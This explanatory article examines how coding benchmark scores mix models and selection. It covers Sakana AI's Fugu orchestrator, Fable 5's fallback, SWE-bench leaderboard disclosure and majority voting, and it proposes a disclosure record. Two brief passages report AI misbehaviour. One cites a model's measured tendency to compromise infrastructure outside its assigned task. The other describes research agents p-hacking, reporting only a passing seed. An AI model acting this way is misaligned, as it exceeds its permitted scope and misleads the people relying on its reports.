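Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the best-known commercial orchestrator in June 2026. It has two main versions, Fugu and Fugu Ultra, and customers call either one like an ordinary model. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the worker models in June included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The company describes the pool of workers as large and diverse but names only these three.

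Fugu is a language model that acts as a router and can choose a different worker each turn. It processes the conversation so far, and a small added layer turns its internal state into one score per worker. The chosen worker then gets the request. Because Fugu doesn't generate text when it routes, the delay is close to that of calling a worker directly.

Sakana AI trained this layer, along with a small set of scaling factors inside the model, in two stages. In the first, every worker attempted each question in a large collection several times. If worker *j* had an average mark of *r̄*ᵢⱼ on question *i*, the training target was

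$$p_i(j)=\frac{e^{\bar r_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{j'}e^{\bar r_{ij'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. With *τ* = 0.1, for example, two workers that average 0.8 and 0.6 would get targets of 88% and 12%. These targets teach Fugu that the second worker is also a reasonable choice, which a label naming only the winner wouldn't.

The second stage used whole coding sessions from environments such as Claude Code and Codex. Sakana AI generated many slightly different versions of the router, ran each on full tasks, and judged them only by whether the task was complete at the end. It then combined the most successful versions into the starting point for the next round. Some workers turned out to be good at planning but unreliable at editing files and using tools, which hadn't been apparent from single questions.

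The design comes from *TRINITY* (2025), an earlier Sakana AI paper in which the coordinator also gave each chosen model the role of thinker, worker or verifier. Fugu drops the roles to save time.

### How Fugu Ultra builds a workflow

Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in plain language, the number of the worker assigned to it, and a list of the earlier results available to that worker. The last step's output is the answer. The method extends *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to divide up problems for larger ones.

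Sakana AI trained Fugu Ultra by reinforcement learning. A plan scored 0 if the software couldn't parse it, 0.5 if it was valid but led to a wrong final answer, and 1 if it led to a correct answer. The training compared several plans for the same question and made the model more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average.

Within a workflow, each worker sees only its own commands and the results on its list. Sakana AI added this separation because the first worker on the project otherwise set the direction for the others, a failure the company calls "orchestration collapse". Workers do see what happened in earlier workflows of the same conversation, so they don't have to explore the project again.

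A plan can be a simple best-of-several, in which two workers solve the problem separately and a third picks or merges their solutions, or a chain in which each step corrects the one before. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, from the access-management software Teleport, registering a second login device produced a validation error. Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server code and into a library, then got stuck. Fugu Ultra had GPT-5.5 start from scratch, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the client, where two processes were interfering with each other. Opus used that diagnosis to work out the fix.

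Opus designed the solution, GPT-5.5 found the cause, and Fugu Ultra decided to ask for a second opinion without showing the first. Dividing the credit by percentage would be arbitrary. Repeated runs could measure whether Opus would have recovered by itself if the system had let it start again from scratch, but a single successful run can't.

### Fugu's scores beside its workers'

Sakana AI published these coding scores in June:

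| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fugu | Fugu Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.8 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 84.8 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| SciCode | 53.5 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 60.1 | 58.7 |

(The two LiveCodeBench sets contain competitive programming problems, and SciCode contains scientific ones.)

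Fugu, the plain router, did badly on SWE-Bench Pro. It scored 59.0%, about the same as GPT-5.5 and ten points below Opus 4.8, which was one of the models it could choose. If Opus's published score holds in Fugu's harness, sending every request to Opus would have easily beaten the trained router.

Fugu Ultra beat all three named workers on four of the five benchmarks. It led the best worker by 4.5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 3.9 on Terminal-Bench, or between three and four Terminal-Bench tasks. Sakana AI gives these leads as 5–6%, which is roughly the gain relative to the best worker's score.

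These margins are small enough for differences in testing to matter. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sakana AI ran its own systems in mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 1,000 turns, but used the scores reported by the workers' developers. GPT 5.5's score on SWE-bench Verified changed by six points between harnesses in Vals AI's tests, more than Fugu Ultra's lead here. Sakana AI also reran SWE-Bench Pro in a second harness and got consistent results, which makes its own figure more credible but not the workers'. The Terminal-Bench comparison is better matched, because Sakana AI used Terminus 2 and looked for the workers' results in the same harness.

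On two other benchmarks, Sakana AI repaired the test software before running Fugu. It patched the LiveCodeBench grader, which could reject valid programs because of how they read their input. It also updated the packages that SciCode's tests depend on, because old versions could fail correct solutions. The worker models' scores came from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. If those testers hadn't made the same repairs, Fugu had an advantage, and its lead over Gemini on SciCode is only 1.2 points.

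Fugu Ultra's lead on LiveCodeBench looks especially fragile beside Sakana AI's earlier figures. *Sakana Fugu*, the company's April announcement of the beta version, lists scores of 90.3% for Gemini 3.1 and 92.4% for the older Opus 4.6. The June table lists 88.5% for Gemini 3.1 and 87.8% for the newer Opus 4.8. Fugu Ultra's 93.2% is 4.7 points above the best worker in the June table, but would be only 0.8 points above the best one in the April table. The two tables may use different subsets of the problems.

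### The missing controls

The technical report compares Fugu with single runs of its workers at their highest reasoning setting. It has no ablation of the orchestrator, such as choosing a worker at random, always using the best worker, or limiting Fugu Ultra to one model. The last would be the most informative, because Opus might gain several points by reviewing and revising its own work, without any second model.

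The report also doesn't compare systems at equal cost, such as one Fugu Ultra run against several Opus 4.8 attempts and a selector for the same total price. The Decoder noted at the launch that Sakana AI hadn't addressed how much orchestration adds to token use and cost.

One experiment compared the models under more equal conditions. Fugu Ultra and three single models each ran 123 automated experiments to improve the training of a small language model, and repeated this with three random seeds. Fugu Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774, and the best single model reached 0.9781. The gap of 0.0007 is smaller than the variation between seeds, which was 0.0019 for Fugu Ultra and 0.0011 for the best single model. The budget fixed the number of experiments and the computing time for each, but not the spending on model calls. Sakana AI calls the single models Models A, B and C and changes which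 is which between demonstrations, so readers can't match this result to the coding table.

Outsiders could run some of the missing controls. According to Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*, customers can exclude models from plain Fugu's pool, and the service reports tokens and cost for each request. A tester could reduce the pool to one worker and compare the results with those from the full pool. This isn't possible with Fugu Ultra, whose pool is fixed.

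### The July and September upgrades

A month after launch, Sakana AI moved Fugu Ultra to newer worker models. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version at the same price, with the strongest results on ProgramBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The announcement doesn't name the new worker models.

According to the README in Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* repository, the company retrains its coordinators whenever it updates the pool. The 7.9-point gain could therefore come from better workers, a better coordinator or both. Running the old coordinator with the new workers would separate the two effects, if it can use them without retraining. Until someone does this, the workers are the most likely main cause, because upgrading the models inside a system usually raises its score even if the coordination stays the same.

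The September update, version 2.0, scored best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks. Two of the five measure coding. They are DeepSWE and SWEFish, which Sakana AI built from its own programming work. Sakana AI now describes the pool as open and specialised models, and says the system doesn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models. The product page names three models that are not in the pool (Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) but doesn't list the ones that are. A separate product, Fugu Max, uses the company's largest pool, whose workers include NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It scored highest on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Sakana AI's comparison.

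"Fugu Ultra" has referred to at least three different systems in about three months. A score from June was measured on a combination of models that a customer in December can no longer call under that name.

### Whether Fugu beat Opus or hired it

Five days after Fugu's launch, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 ran a headline saying that Fugu had hired Opus rather than beaten it. The article, *Fable平替登顶真相* (2026), observes that Fugu Ultra calls the same models it defeats in its own results table to do the work, and that the combined score then goes under Fugu's name. The same complaint applies to LLM-as-a-Verifier, which outscored the model that wrote its solutions.

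Sakana AI has been open about Fugu being a multi-model system presented as one model. The README opens by calling it "a multi-agent system delivered as one model", and the technical report lists the three workers in the same table as the results. Sakana AI's launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, is less precise. It calls the system "a single foundation model", a term that normally means one large trained network.

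Sakana AI treats the choice of worker models as proprietary and doesn't show customers which models handled a request. The public code doesn't show this either. *How Fugu Is Implemented*, a researcher's technical inspection, found that the repository only installs access to the closed service.

A dispatcher can beat the strongest model in its pool if the models are good at different tasks, so some critics were wrong to argue that it never can. Random dispatching between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 scored higher than either model did alone. 新智元 itself cites the 73.7% on SWE-Bench Pro as evidence that combining models produced a real gain. It probably did, but because the workers' scores were taken from other companies' runs, both the size of the gain and the trained orchestrator's contribution to it are uncertain.

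Sakana AI also claimed that Fugu Ultra stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5, which wasn't in the pool because US export controls had cut off access to it. The claim is reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fugu Ultra's 82.1% is within the range of published scores for Fable 5 (80.4% to 84.3%), but not for SWE-Bench Pro, where Fable 5 scored 80.0%, more than six points above Fugu Ultra.

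Early users ran too few tests to be conclusive, and their results disagreed on cost. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School waited 30 minutes for an interactive 3D town that he judged acceptable but not as good as Fable's. Mark Santos had Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 build the same small game. Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32. Opus took 79 minutes, cost $37.85 and got stuck in a loop twice, but Santos preferred its game.

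### Fallback and the Artificial Analysis chart

Fable 5 wasn't purely one model either, because the service included a fallback model. In June 2026, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, objected to an Artificial Analysis chart that ranked it beside single models. The reply was that the index compares services.

Artificial Analysis disclosed the fallback both on its model page, which lists the entry as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", and in its launch article (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the article, Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the tasks behind Fable 5's leading score of 64.9, most of them science questions. On a set of agentic office tasks, the rate was 2%.

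The label is consistent with the reply that the index compares services, but the article says Fable 5 put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of "any other lab's best model". Delangue's objection applies to that claim because it compares models. If the index does rank services, an orchestrator like Fugu qualifies on the same terms as Fable 5.

The effect of letting a fallback model answer blocked questions depends on the benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with them marked wrong. Marking them wrong lowered Fable 5's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

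Neither figure isolates the underlying model's ability. The higher one includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts a refusal as an inability to answer. The lower figure does describe what a customer gets with the fallback switched off.

Testers on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, separated the tasks by which models had worked on them. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. This is a cleaner record, but it doesn't show that the switch lowered the pass rate by five points, because the filter picks out particular subjects and those tasks may be harder. In Claude Code, the switch appears only in a separate log entry, so a tester who reads just the answers won't see it.

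For coding, the fallback rate can be much higher than the 8% average. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench run fell back to Opus 4.8 on about a fifth of trials, and a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Sakana AI's July announcement, which claimed that Fugu Ultra beat Fable 5 in complex coding, reported some of its strongest gains on ProgramBench. If the Fable 5 score in that comparison came from a run with fallback, Fugu Ultra was being compared partly with Opus 4.8, a model from its own original pool.

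Artificial Analysis also tested the next version, Fable 5.1, with Anthropic's default fallback, and reports that the older models produced about 4% of the output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The June figure was a share of tasks rather than tokens, so the fallback rate may not have halved. A fallback that answers a short science question uses few tokens but can still determine whether the question is scored as correct.

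## What leaderboards show and what repositories say

TRAE, a coding agent from ByteDance, scores 75.2% on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Each row gives a name, a date, the percentage of tasks solved and a link. To find out which model wrote TRAE's patches, and whether another model chose among them, a reader has to check the files behind the row.

### From the leaderboard row to the logs

Teams enter SWE-bench through a pull request to a public repository, attaching the grader's output and execution logs. The repository also holds a README and a metadata file with a field for models. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) identified the models behind as many entries as they could. For TRAE, they list Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

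The list names four models but doesn't give their roles. All four might have written patches, or three might have written them while the fourth chose, or one might only have searched the code for the others. The title of ByteDance's paper on the system describes an agent "with test-time scaling", a term Together AI used for generating 16 patches and picking one. This suggests that TRAE also chose among several patches, but a reader who knows that still can't tell from the list which model deserves credit for the ones it submitted.

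Logs can show how the submitted patch was chosen only if they include the discarded candidates and every call to the selector. The grader's output is not enough because it covers only the submitted patch.

In the cases covered so far, the headline gives the name of whatever the developer is releasing. DeepSWE-Preview is a model, LLM-as-a-Verifier is a selection method and Fugu is an orchestrator. The number of attempts usually appears in a note or a launch post rather than the headline. READMEs vary the most, probably because developers use them as both documentation and advertising.

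A leaderboard row that names no model leaves out information, while one that names four models without their roles is ambiguous, because readers can draw the wrong conclusion even if every word is true. The retelling that gave DeepSWE-Preview "59% Pass@1" was false. None of these is evidence of intent to mislead, and a leaderboard row with four fields has no room to list a selector.

### What SWE-bench entries disclose

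Martinez and Franch went through every entry on the leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, an older set of 300 tasks. For each entry, they followed the link, searched Google for the system's name, read the README and metadata, and looked through the submitters' LinkedIn pages. If an article reported results for several models, they took the model whose score matched the leaderboard. Their first study, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), covered 178 entries and 80 distinct systems. Their 2026 study covers 212 entries from 77 submitters, up to September 18, 2025.

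The LinkedIn searches show how much the official files left out. Even after all this work, Martinez and Franch couldn't find any model for 27 of the 212 entries:

| Leaderboard | Entries | One model | Several models | No model named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 79 | 55 | 15 | 9 |
| Verified | 133 | 94 | 21 | 18 |

The unnamed entries weren't the leaders. The best of the 18 on Verified scored 65.8%, when the top of the leaderboard was 76.8%. Entries with several models were much more prominent. Nine of the 21 on Verified scored at least 70%, compared with a median of 46.6% for the whole leaderboard. These were the best results for the leading combinations:

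| Models listed | Best score on Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% |
| The four models listed for TRAE | 75.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini | 74.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 73.2% |

This isn't good evidence that combining models helps. The entries with several models tend to use newer models, and an entry that lists only Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher than all of them.

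An entry that names only one model may still have used several attempts per task. The 76.8% entry, from the software company EPAM, lists only Claude 4 Sonnet, which could mean one attempt per task or 20 attempts that Sonnet then compared. CodeMonkeys, for example, used the second method. The number of entries that used selection could therefore be much higher than the 21 that list several models.

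Systems that list the same two models can also use them quite differently. AgentScope, which scored 63.4%, combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Qwen2.5. Martinez and Franch note that submitters typically fine-tune open models for narrow jobs such as evaluating patches, and they take AgentScope as a sign that such a model can improve a system built on a closed one. CodeMonkeys also used Sonnet and a small Qwen model, but there Qwen only flagged relevant files. A metadata file that lists "Claude, Qwen" doesn't show whether Qwen chose among solutions or searched for files.

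The evidence that Qwen helped AgentScope is also weak. The best entry that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 62.8%, only three tasks lower than AgentScope, and it came from a different system. Without AgentScope's score before Qwen's contribution, we can't tell whether the difference came from Qwen, the harness, the number of attempts or luck.

The 2025 study examined how the systems work as well as which models they use. Martinez and Franch divided the repair process into seven phases, from preparing the repository to generating, verifying and ranking patches. A selector would work in the last two. The systems ranged from a single model with no agent loop to groups of agents that decide their own workflow, and no design was consistently best. A reader therefore can't tell from a high score whether a selector was involved.

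Martinez and Franch also raise the possibility that a team tests its system with several models and submits only the best result. The team would then be selecting by score on the grading tests themselves, as would a team that repeated one configuration and entered its highest-scoring run. Given the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between identical runs, the best of ten would score roughly one to three points above the average. Martinez and Franch don't accuse any team of this. Their example of good practice is Princeton University, which submitted 21 entries for mini-SWE-agent, each with a different model.

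### The case for allowing closed entries

SWE-bench did not require entrants to explain how they got their results. Some entries came with a research paper, but many, including those from IBM and Amazon, did not. In their 2025 study, Martinez and Franch defend this policy because it lets startups and large companies show what their technology can do while protecting their intellectual property. Without it, they argue, the leaderboard would represent mostly academic work.

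Martinez and Franch are more cautious in their 2026 study and describe a trade-off between transparency and participation. Companies submitted 74 of the 133 entries on Verified (56%), which the researchers consider consistent with the idea that light requirements encourage companies to take part. But they describe Lite's requirements as equally light, and companies submitted only 41% of the entries there. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps the prestige of Verified, the newer benchmark.

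The defence is more convincing for source code than for the role each model played. A company's prompts, tools and search methods may be worth protecting, but stating that one model wrote eight patches and another chose among them reveals much less. Some companies consider even this a secret, as Sakana AI does with its worker models, and a strict rule might keep them off the leaderboard. Martinez and Franch recommend a compromise in which teams must provide a small amount of metadata, enough to show how they achieved their results.

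The SWE-bench team partly avoids the problem by testing models itself. On the SWE-bench site, a menu marked "Agent" switches between the mini-SWE-agent results, which compare models, and the full leaderboard, which compares outside systems. The two kinds of score look identical, and a screenshot or copied score doesn't preserve the menu setting.

Terminal-Bench is clearer about the number of attempts because it averages the five requested. But a harness such as TurboAgent could still choose among several solutions within each attempt, and the score would not show it.

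### "Official" leaderboards on Hugging Face

SWE-bench at least grades every entry with the same tests. On many other leaderboards, the developers report their own scores.

In September, 이 (2026) reported in *비드래프트 '다윈-180B-RSI', 허깅페이스 5개 벤치마크 1위* that the Korean developer VIDRAFT had announced that its model Darwin-180B-RSI ranked first on five leaderboards officially recognised by Hugging Face. The scores included 94.44% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

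Hugging Face labels certain benchmarks as official, but the label applies to the leaderboards, not the scores on them. The site builds each ranking from small score files in the models' repositories, which are added by a model's developer or proposed by someone else. Hugging Face doesn't run the test. Each row has a `verified` field, which is true only if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, used a particular open-source testing tool, and produced a cryptographic token as proof.

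In October 2026 VIDRAFT checked how many rows had that proof and published the results on the developer site dev.to. Blanco (2026) reports in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* that 44 of the 49 official benchmarks had entries, with 1,108 rows from 102 organisations. None of the rows, including the 44 in first place, was marked as verified.

VIDRAFT has an interest in the subject because it held 11 of those first places under the name FINAL-Bench, but its results failed the test, as did everyone else's. The count is easy to repeat because Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to list the official benchmarks and download their rankings.

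Nobody had used the one route by which Hugging Face could confirm that a run took place as described, but that doesn't mean the 1,108 scores are wrong. Verification wouldn't necessarily settle who deserves credit for a score, because the token shows where an evaluation ran but not how many answers the model gave or how the tester chose among them.

Submitters can explain how they measured a score in an optional `notes` field. VIDRAFT found notes on 28 of the 44 leading rows, including all 11 of its own and 17 of the other 33. The remaining 16 gave no indication of how their scores were measured. VIDRAFT designed this comparison and looks good in it, but its notes do appear to be more complete than most. A link in the separate `source` field doesn't show that an outsider ran the test. Seven of VIDRAFT's 11 links led to its own model page.

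### A perfect score from 16 answers

VIDRAFT's first place on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, shows why the notes matter. Its model scores 100, while the next developer's model, Beam-1.0, scores 97.70. VIDRAFT's score uses *majority voting*, written maj@16, in which the model answers each problem 16 times and the most common answer counts. Blanco reports that the same model's average accuracy was 98.75%.

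AIME has 30 problems a year, so 16 answers to each make 480, and 98.75% means that 474 were right. None of the six wrong answers was the most common answer to its problem, so voting, which involved no other model, raised the score to 100%. In the terms used for coding, 98.75% is the random baseline, voting is the selector, and the selection gain is 1.25 points.

Beam's 97.70% is almost certainly an average over repeated runs, because one pass or one majority vote on 30 problems can only give a multiple of 3.33%, such as 96.67% or 100%. The leaderboard therefore compares VIDRAFT's majority vote with Beam's average. Comparing averages for both models reduces VIDRAFT's lead from 2.30 points to 1.05, or about five answers in 480 if Beam also had 16 runs.

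Majority voting suits mathematics because every AIME answer is a whole number, so identical answers are easy to count. Two correct patches for the same bug rarely have identical text, so coding systems need a more elaborate method, such as a similarity score or a model that reads the patches. But a coding score, like a math score, can fail to show that selection took place. The score of 100 is correct for the procedure that produced it, but the row encourages readers to compare it with scores from another procedure.

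Some of the other leads are too small to mean much even if the procedures match. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, VIDRAFT's model leads by 0.12 points, or about 14 questions. Blanco estimates the standard error of the difference at 0.42 points, which is probably too high because both models answered the same questions. But by the rule for paired results, a lead of 14 questions would be significant only if the models differed on about 50 questions or fewer, which is very unlikely when each model misses about 1,400.

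### Claude 4 and the internal scoring model

Anthropic disclosed its use of selection when it launched Claude 4 in May 2025, but in a place where the disclosure is easily lost. The launch table gave two SWE-bench Verified scores for each model. Claude Sonnet 4 had 72.7% and 80.2%, and Claude Opus 4 had 72.5% and 79.4%.

Anthropic explained the higher figures in a methodology note. It sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded the patches that broke the tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The procedure didn't use the hidden tests, so by Anthropic's description the scores are fair Best@k results.

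Selection and the extra attempts together added 7.5 points to Sonnet's published single-attempt score and 6.9 to Opus's. The note didn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't judge the cost. It also didn't identify the scoring model, so they can't tell whether Claude or a separately trained model chose among Claude's solutions. The gain also includes the effect of filtering solutions with the visible tests, which doesn't require a model.

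The higher scores didn't appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Martinez and Franch found that in September 2025 its top score was still 76.8%, and Anthropic's best entry, for Opus 4, had 73.2%. The launch table lists both 80.2% and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with the leaderboard, the first score would put Sonnet above EPAM's system, which used Sonnet to reach 76.8%, and the second would put it below.

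The table was not misleading, since it showed both scores and the note described how they differed. But if someone copies the higher score without the note, readers can't tell whether it came from a single attempt or from selection among several solutions, and a later writer who calls it a single-attempt score would be wrong.

### Five small models and Claude Fable 5

The more recent title of the slee-persis repository, *GVS5H*, reveals more about the system than most. It says that five Qwen3.8-27B models match Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, and that they provide Fable 5's level of coding for a fifth of the price, or on a single graphics card.

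Readers can tell from the word "five" that this is not one model's score, but not how the five work together. Since they are all the same model, the system might generate five programs and pick one, in which case the baseline is an average single answer from Qwen3.8-27B. The models might instead correct one another's work, and then the fair comparison is one copy with the same number of tries at revising its own program. Competitive programming problems also usually come with sample tests, and a system that runs them before submitting may score much higher without any judgement from a second model.

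Whether the Qwen system "matches" Fable 5 depends on how Fable 5 was run. If Fable 5 had one attempt while the Qwen system had five, the result is a fair comparison of price but not of the models' abilities. The same question applied to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also needed five attempts and a selector to overtake Fable 5. To judge the claim, readers need Qwen's score by itself, the rule that produces the final answer, and Fable 5's settings and number of attempts.

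A published score for Fable 5 can't replace the missing baseline. Fable 5 scores 89.78% on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard, but that score is for Vals AI's own version of the benchmark, not the hard subset. Vals AI stopped running new models on the benchmark because the scores had saturated, with the top three all between 89% and 91%.

"Fable 5 level coding" is the more doubtful part of the title because it extends a result on short, self-contained problems to programming in general. Fixing a bug in a large repository requires finding the right code and keeping everything else working, and five small models could do well on competition problems but be much worse at this. The phrase is ambiguous rather than false, since "coding" can refer to either kind of work.

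### Scores copied from one launch to the next

Published benchmark results now commonly leave out the setup, even when no selector is known to be involved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within a week in early September 2026. The machine-learning writer Benjamin Marie compared their published results and complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that the companies gave very little information about the harness, prompts, tools, sampling strategy and evaluation method. Readers would expect a description of the sampling strategy to include the number of attempts and any choice among them.

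On DeepSWE (the 2026 benchmark, not the earlier model), Meta announced 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Fable 5.1. Each company ran its own model under its own conditions. The top three scores are within 1.7 points, and Vals AI has found larger differences when the same model runs in two different harnesses.

Many of the competitors' scores in the launch tables came from other sources. Google and Meta both took their DeepSWE comparisons from the company DataCurve's public leaderboard, and disclosed this in their methodology documents. Google also copied a score for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table contained the same four Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores that Anthropic had published, along with one from Google. Marie considers this strong evidence that OpenAI copied them.

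Marie objects that the new model often gets a fresh run with the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a search for the best configuration, while its rivals' scores are older. That search is also a form of selection, and it can favour the new model without appearing in the table. He doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test is the same. Reusing a score can even be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness.

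Copying can also separate a score from the details of its run, because the number alone fits in a table cell. One company may announce a score with a footnote, a second may list it in a table with a general statement about sources, and a news report may then repeat it with neither.

Some of the scores that should have matched were far apart:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
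|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

As Marie points out, differences this large are unlikely to come from the models alone. The companies may have used different benchmark versions, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

A difference in setup explains the gaps between Meta's and Anthropic's scores better than an attempt by each company to make its rivals look worse. Meta did give Anthropic's model a lower score on OSWorld than Anthropic did, which would fit either explanation. But on AutomationBench, Meta's score for Opus 5 was nearly twice as high as Anthropic's own.

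## What must be disclosed for a score to be interpretable

People who read the same coding score have different questions and need different numbers to answer them. A programmer may want to download a model and run it on her own machines, while a company may be choosing between coding services. A government tester may need to know whether the model could help someone attack a computer network.

### Which number answers which question

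| Question | Number that answers it |
|---|---|
| What can these weights do alone? | Pass@1 in a simple, named harness |
| What does a customer get from the service? | The score of the service as sold, with its price per task |
| How far do the model's abilities reach with help? | Best@k with a strong selector, and oracle pass@k as the upper limit |

The programmer should look at pass@1, because she will run the model without a selector. She also needs to know the harness. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the model fixed but had the harness shorten old tool results during long runs and step in when the model stalled or repeated itself. With a small context window of 20,480 tokens, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to *Harness or Model?* (2026), the change did almost nothing with a large window. The change would therefore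 matter much more to a programmer with limited memory on her graphics card than to one with plenty.

To decide whether the patches are good enough, the company needs a test of the configuration it will be paying for, with the same fallback rules, selector and default settings. It doesn't need to know which model wrote each patch. The configuration matters for safety as well as skill. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's measured tendency to compromise infrastructure outside its assigned task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with OpenAI's research setup. Someone who puts the same model in a homemade harness can't count on that reduction.

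Government testers have the most use for an assisted score, since an attacker can make many attempts and use other models. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It warns that an evaluation can badly misjudge a model if it omits *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts, settings and other conditions to bring out what the model can do.

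A developer has no hidden tests for choosing among solutions, but an attacker often has an equivalent check, since an exploit either gets into the target or doesn't. If failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed, oracle pass@k is close to what the attacker can achieve. If one failure would alert the defenders, pass@1 or Best@k is more realistic. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), makes a related distinction between tests of a single trial and tests of a user who asks for the same thing in hundreds of ways.

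Safety reports need to describe the help a model received as carefully as its result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state the sampling strategy, tools, scaffolding, resource limits and any fine-tuning. A best-of-16 run would fall under sampling strategy.

### The minimum record

Every score needs a benchmark version and a harness. When a system makes several attempts or uses several models, readers need a longer record.

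The disclosure should start with a list of every model that writes, chooses, edits or advises, with its version and role. Without the roles, readers can't tell which model to credit, as with TRAE's leaderboard entry. An adviser belongs on the list even if it writes no code, because its advice can change the candidate solutions. The disclosure should also give the run date, because companies sometimes point an existing API name at a different model without announcing it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) includes the date in its proposed run record for this reason.

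The record should state the number of candidates per task so that readers don't mistake a best-of-16 score for a single attempt. If the candidates come from more than one model, it should give the number from each model and the total. Those numbers would have clarified what "3 trajectories each" meant in the April note for LLM-as-a-Verifier.

Readers also need to know what information the selector received. A note such as "issue and patches only" would distinguish a fair Best@k score from one like that in *SWE-World*, where the selector had access to the answers.

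Whether a retry invalidates a result depends on the reason for it. Restarting an attempt after a container crash is fine, but restarting it because the patch failed the hidden tests uses those tests to select the solution. Discarding a whole run because of a low score has the same effect on a larger scale. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls it p-hacking when an agent tries many tests or random seeds and reports the one that clears a threshold, and notes that typical systems don't record the discarded comparisons. The International Network recommends recording discarded settings and adjusting the setup on tasks that aren't used for the final score.

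Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that without the total cost, a reader can't tell a single attempt from a search through a thousand trajectories. Leaving out selection costs also makes a system with a small generator look cheaper than it is.

The record should give pass@1, the random baseline, Best@k and oracle pass@k, so that readers can see how many points the selector added and how many more a better one could add. It needs both pass@1 and the random baseline because they can differ, for example in a mixed pool.

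The report should also give the strongest participating model's score when working alone. Without it, if a large model chooses among a small model's patches, readers may mistake a good result for evidence that small models have caught up with large ones.

With logs of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, outsiders can check the rest of the record. They can recompute the baseline, confirm that the submitted patch matches one of the candidates, and look for cheating. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that automated log analysis found a data leak in one of its agents for TAU-bench, which invalidated that agent's results. The US standards agency NIST also recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating, with help from AI tools when there are too many to read.

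### One record filled in

Suppose a company sells a coding system called Harrier. A small open-weight model, Wren, writes the patches, and a larger commercial model, Osprey, chooses among them. All three are invented, and so are the figures in this example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and harness | 500 repository tasks, version 1.3; shell-only harness, version 2.1 |
| Writes | Wren-30B, version 1.2 |
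| Chooses | Osprey 2, October 14, 2026 build |
| Edits or advises | None |
| Candidates per task | 8, all from Wren |
| Selector sees | Issue, patches and results of the project's public tests; no hidden tests, official fix or trajectories |
| Retries | 31 of 4,000 attempts, all after container crashes |
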